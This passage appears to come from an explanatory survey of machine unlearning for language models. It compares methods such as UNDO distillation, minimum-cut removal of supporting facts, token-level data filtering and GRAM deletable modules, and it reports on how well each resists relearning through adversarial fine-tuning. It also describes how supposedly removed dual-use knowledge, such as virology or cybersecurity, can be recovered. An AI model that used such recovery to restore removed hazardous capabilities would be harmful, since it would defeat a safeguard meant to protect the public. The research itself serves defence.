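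Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand later tampering) followed a different pattern. The answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that these methods amplified neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times, or by hundreds of times for TAR. The damage therefore also reached unrelated text. Under either pattern, the utility loss depends on how widely the disturbance spreads and is a poor measure of how much knowledge is gone.

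The Microsoft Research study *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that information a model appears to have forgotten can still be recovered.

### Starting from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that two models can behave alike and still differ in what their weights contain. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's output probabilities until the KL divergence was close to zero.

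By the strictest behavioural standard, a model whose outputs match the reference model's has unlearned perfectly. To test how deep the removal went, Lee and colleagues trained both models further on Korean and measured how fast each learned it. The matched model learned much faster than the reference, so its weights still held something useful about Korean. A student trained from random weights to match the same outputs learned about as slowly as the reference. The results were similar when the model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. DUET distils into the model's existing weights, so a close match to its teacher is not evidence of deep removal.

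Developers rarely have a retrained reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first unlearned the target by an ordinary method, then distilled the resulting model into a randomly initialized student using unlabelled training text. The student kept the desired abilities and resisted relearning far better than its teacher, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

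The student's results depend on the teacher's. In the arithmetic test, the teacher unlearned with RMU scored 62 per cent on addition and subtraction and 6.8 per cent on the operations it was meant to forget. The teacher unlearned with MaxEnt, which trains the model towards giving every token equal probability on the text to be forgotten, scored 80 per cent and 1.3 per cent. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was also less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the MaxEnt teacher.

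### Damaging the weights on purpose

Training a fresh student costs about as much as training a new model. UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs) starts the student partway between the unlearned model and a random one:

**student's starting weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number**

The random number comes from the distribution that developers use to initialise a new network. With α at 0, the student starts as the unlearned model, and with α and β both at 1, it starts as a fresh one. Suppose an unlearned weight is 0.5 and the random number is 0.2. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the starting weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight. β turned out to matter much less than α.

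The damaged student then trains to match the unlearned model until it regains at least 95 per cent of that model's retained performance, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger α makes the removal deeper and the repair longer. Lee and colleagues express depth as

**(UNDO's result − plain unlearning's result) / (filtered model's result − plain unlearning's result)**

where each result is performance on the forget task after the same further training. If plain unlearning lets accuracy climb back to 60 per cent, a filtered model reaches 10 and the UNDO model 20, the depth is (20 − 60) / (10 − 60) = 0.8. These figures are invented. In the experiments, an α of 0.2 already made a visible difference for Korean, but arithmetic needed 0.55 or more.

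At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as the filtered model, but used only 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The reduction in compute may be smaller than it looks, because the comparison counts training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher once over the text. By the usual estimate, a forward pass takes a third of the computation of an ordinary training step, so 60 to 80 per cent of the steps is about 80 to 107 per cent of the computation. The reduction in labelling is much more certain, because perfect filtering would require someone to classify the whole training collection.

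UNDO did less well on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open model, after unlearning WMDP material with MaxEnt or RMU. With α at 0.25 and no noise, UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but the MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between depth of removal and utility. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to too little repair, since the distillation text amounted to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would take far more compute.

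In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, one commenter had expected much stronger results from UNDO. The commenter proposed training a classifier on the small labelled sample to decide, token by token, what the student should skip. This method would not need an unlearned teacher, so the student would not copy a teacher's damage.

UNDO is easiest to justify when a developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning before the distillation adds little compute.

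### Removing the facts that support a fact

A model may also infer a forgotten fact from others it still knows. For example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can work it out if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a developer removes the supporting facts too.

DUMIC queries the model about people connected to the target, searches the model's intermediate layers for further names, and collects chains of facts that link the target fact's subject to its object. A second language model checks whether each chain implies the target fact. Removing every fact in every chain is unnecessary, so DUMIC looks for a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks all the chains. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it.

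Suppose the model links Ron to Arthur with confidence 0.9 and Arthur to Ginny with 0.7, and links Ron to Molly with 0.8 and Molly to Ginny with 0.6. Removing all four facts loses a total confidence of 3.0. Removing only the second fact in each chain loses 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, and still leaves no connection between Ron and Ginny through either parent.

Wang and colleagues unlearned 100 facts about Harry Potter from two models with about 30 billion weights each, much larger than most models in this field. They chose the facts with the most supporting chains. The forgetting score in the table is the average score of those chains. A chain scores 100 if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the percentage drop in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 25. "Nearby" is the share of neighbouring facts on which the model gives the same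 answer as before unlearning. BBH is a collection of reasoning problems.

| Model, method and facts removed | Forgetting | Nearby | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, original | 0 | 100 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Gradient ascent, targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 81.6 | 89.4 |
| Gradient ascent, all supporting facts | 96.3 | 70.7 | 81.4 | 87.4 |
| Gradient ascent, minimum cut | 92.6 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 88.6 |
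| Gemma4-31B, original | 0 | 100 | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| Gradient ascent, targets only | 55.2 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Gradient ascent, all supporting facts | 100.0 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, minimum cut | 69.0 | 90.5 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| SimNPO, targets only | 41.9 | 89.8 | 74.6 | 78.8 |
| SimNPO, all supporting facts | 80.9 | 79.0 | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| SimNPO, minimum cut | 68.7 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 73.8 |

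Under gradient ascent, Gemma lost all of its nearby answers and all of its measured reasoning, but its MMLU score fell by only 2.2 points, so MMLU misses nearly all of the damage. A model that gets every question wrong scores 100 on forgetting, so Gemma's score of 100 isn't evidence of successful unlearning. Each question had five options, one of them "Unknown", so a model that guessed at random would still have matched its earlier answers about a fifth of the time. Gemma never matched them, which suggests that it gave the same useless reply to everything.

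SimNPO removed the same facts from the same model and kept 79 per cent of the nearby answers, so removing the supporting facts did not make that collapse unavoidable. The minimum cut restored most of what gradient ascent had destroyed, but it also gave up much of the extra forgetting. On Qwen with gradient ascent, it gained less than 4 points on nearby facts for about the same loss in forgetting. It was far more useful with NPO and a retain term, where nearby agreement on Qwen rose from 61.3 to 89.1 per cent while forgetting fell only from 94.7 to 88.3.

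The runs also differed in length, because Wang and colleagues kept the last of five passes at which accuracy on a separate utility set stayed above 80 per cent. Some of the differences between rows may therefore come from the amount of training. This could explain why Gemma retained slightly more nearby answers under the minimum cut than when trained to forget only the targets.

The nearby score excludes the supporting facts, because the method removes them on purpose. Arthur Weasley's relation to his children is harmless information, but a reader who asks about it now gets a wrong answer that isn't counted in any column. For a private person, the supporting facts might include the names and addresses of relatives who never asked for removal.

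The search took about 80 seconds per target, or a little over two hours for 100 targets, and the training after it was ordinary unlearning. The method became less effective as the number of targets grew. The average forgetting score under the minimum cut on Qwen was 99 for 50 targets, 92 for 100 and 73 for 200, perhaps because the search found fewer of the chains for the later targets. The method also works at the level of questions and answers, so breaking every known chain doesn't show that the weights no longer hold the facts.

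### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not know can leave that material out of pretraining. Models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch without text on dual-use topics, knew little about biological threats and were substantially resistant to tampering. Methods applied after training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of further training on harmful text.

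How much other knowledge a model loses depends on how finely the developer filters its training data. If a chemistry textbook has one dangerous page, a filter that discards whole documents removes the rest of the book too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead, and finds that this reduces the unwanted ability just as much while doing less harm to the wanted ones.

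Filtering also became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token filtering did about as well on the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Token filtering was also ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. The paper suggests that filtering could have a drawback that utility tests would miss, because a model may need some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise a request it should refuse.

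A filter has to label the whole training collection, and it will make mistakes. *Selective gradient masking*, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in December 2025, keeps the text but steers hazardous knowledge into a chosen part of the weights, which the developer removes after training. Restoring the removed ability took seven times as much retraining as it did after ordinary unlearning. That figure and the tenfold one for token filtering come from different tests, so they don't show which method removes knowledge more deeply.

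Confining a subject in this way can also protect other subjects, as Wybitul and colleagues' Wikipedia models showed.

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), from July 2026, extends the idea to several subjects at once. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains the procedure, which Anthropic developed with the company AE Studio:

1. Add a group of extra neurons to every layer for each dual-use subject. Together, the groups for one subject form a module.
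2. On general text, train the model in the usual way.
3. On virology text, let the model use all its general knowledge to make predictions, but update only the virology module.
4. After training, delete the module for ordinary users and keep it for approved ones.

Four modules can each be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. With filtering, each version would need its own run.

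In a first test on children's stories, a small GRAM model with one topic switched off performed almost identically to a model trained without that topic. A larger model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering the topic out of the training data did, and the ability was about as hard to restore by retraining. General performance did not degrade. Anthropic repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and the performance gap between having a module on and off widened as the models grew.

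These are the best results so far for keeping utility while removing a subject deeply. However, they measure how well the model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks. An average over general text can also miss a loss in a small field closely related to the target, for the same reason that MMLU does. Virology papers contain a lot of ordinary cell biology, and removing the module also removes whatever the model learned only from those papers. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

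### Can dual-use knowledge come out cleanly?

Sceptics can argue that no method will remove dangerous knowledge without harming legitimate work. That work often requires the same knowledge. Someone who repairs a security flaw has to understand how an attacker would exploit it, and vaccine research depends on virology.

The way models store facts strengthens the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, removal took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing that neuron to hide the tool could weaken the model's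 answer about the Bible.

According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that erased hazardous knowledge might do badly on today's benchmarks, because it would also damage the model's knowledge of related subjects. Methods that hide knowledge would then score better than methods that remove it. Inc. Russia, a business publication, notes that the study covers particular models and methods, so it does not prove that complete removal is impossible.

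GRAM is the strongest evidence that removal need not damage a model's general abilities. Ordinary training produces neurons that are shared between subjects, but a model trained differently can keep a subject in weights that the developer can delete. The UNDO experiments support the same conclusion on a small scale, although English and Korean are much easier to separate than vaccine research and weapons research.

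Better separation does not help people such as virologists whose legitimate work needs the removed knowledge, because it only makes the loss more complete. The practical answer is to control access. With GRAM, a developer can leave the virology module in place for a vetted laboratory, much as Li and colleagues proposed serving the unaltered model to approved researchers. People with a legitimate use but no approval still go without that knowledge.

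The difficult cases involve knowledge that is related to the target but not part of it. RMU, for example, lowered Yi-34B's virology score far more than its overall MMLU score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, even the minimum cut changed between 5 and 25 per cent of answers about neighbouring facts, depending on the model and method. Anthropic itself says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, and calls this an open problem. The sceptics are probably right about some subjects, and a developer can identify them only by testing the model on harmless questions from the same field.

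### The options compared

The results below come from different models and tests, so the table shows the kind of cost to expect from each option and doesn't rank them precisely.

| Option | Retained utility | Depth of removal | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | From almost no loss to collapse | Often shallow: 14 of 23 models still ranked most known answers first | A short training run |
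| Distillation into a fresh student | Depends on the teacher, whose damage the student copies | Sometimes close to a filtered model, in small tests | About a full training run |
| UNDO | Usually at least 95% of the teacher's in small tests; MMLU 4.88% lower on Gemma-2-2B | Up to that of a filtered model in small tests; less on WMDP | 60–80% of the steps of retraining at the strongest setting |
| Removing all supporting facts | MMLU changes by −3.0 to +0.2 points; 0–94% of nearby answers unchanged | Blocks most inference from related facts, with one exception; depth in the weights unknown | Ordinary unlearning plus about 80 seconds of search per target |
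| Removing a minimum cut | MMLU changes by −1.8 to 0 points; 75–95% of nearby answers unchanged | Usually blocks less than removing all supporting facts | The same |
| Filtering the pretraining data | Small loss if the filter works on tokens; larger if it discards documents | Deep, and more effective in larger models | A full training run for each version, plus labels for all the data |
| GRAM | No loss in predicting general text | About the same as filtering | One training run for all versions, plus labels for the dual-use text |

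Gradient ascent with a retain term on Gemma is the exception in the fourth row. It scored only 20.8 for forgetting, even when the forget set included all the supporting facts.

Filtering and GRAM have the best combination of deep removal and retained utility, but both require the developer to choose the subjects before training. Developers can do this for virology or cybersecurity, but not for a person who asks for erasure a year after release or a publisher who sues over a book that nobody had flagged. For those requests, the developer has to choose between distillation, which takes most of the compute of a training run, and a method that takes little compute but may only hide the content. A developer with many such requests could collect them and distil once, if legal deadlines allow.
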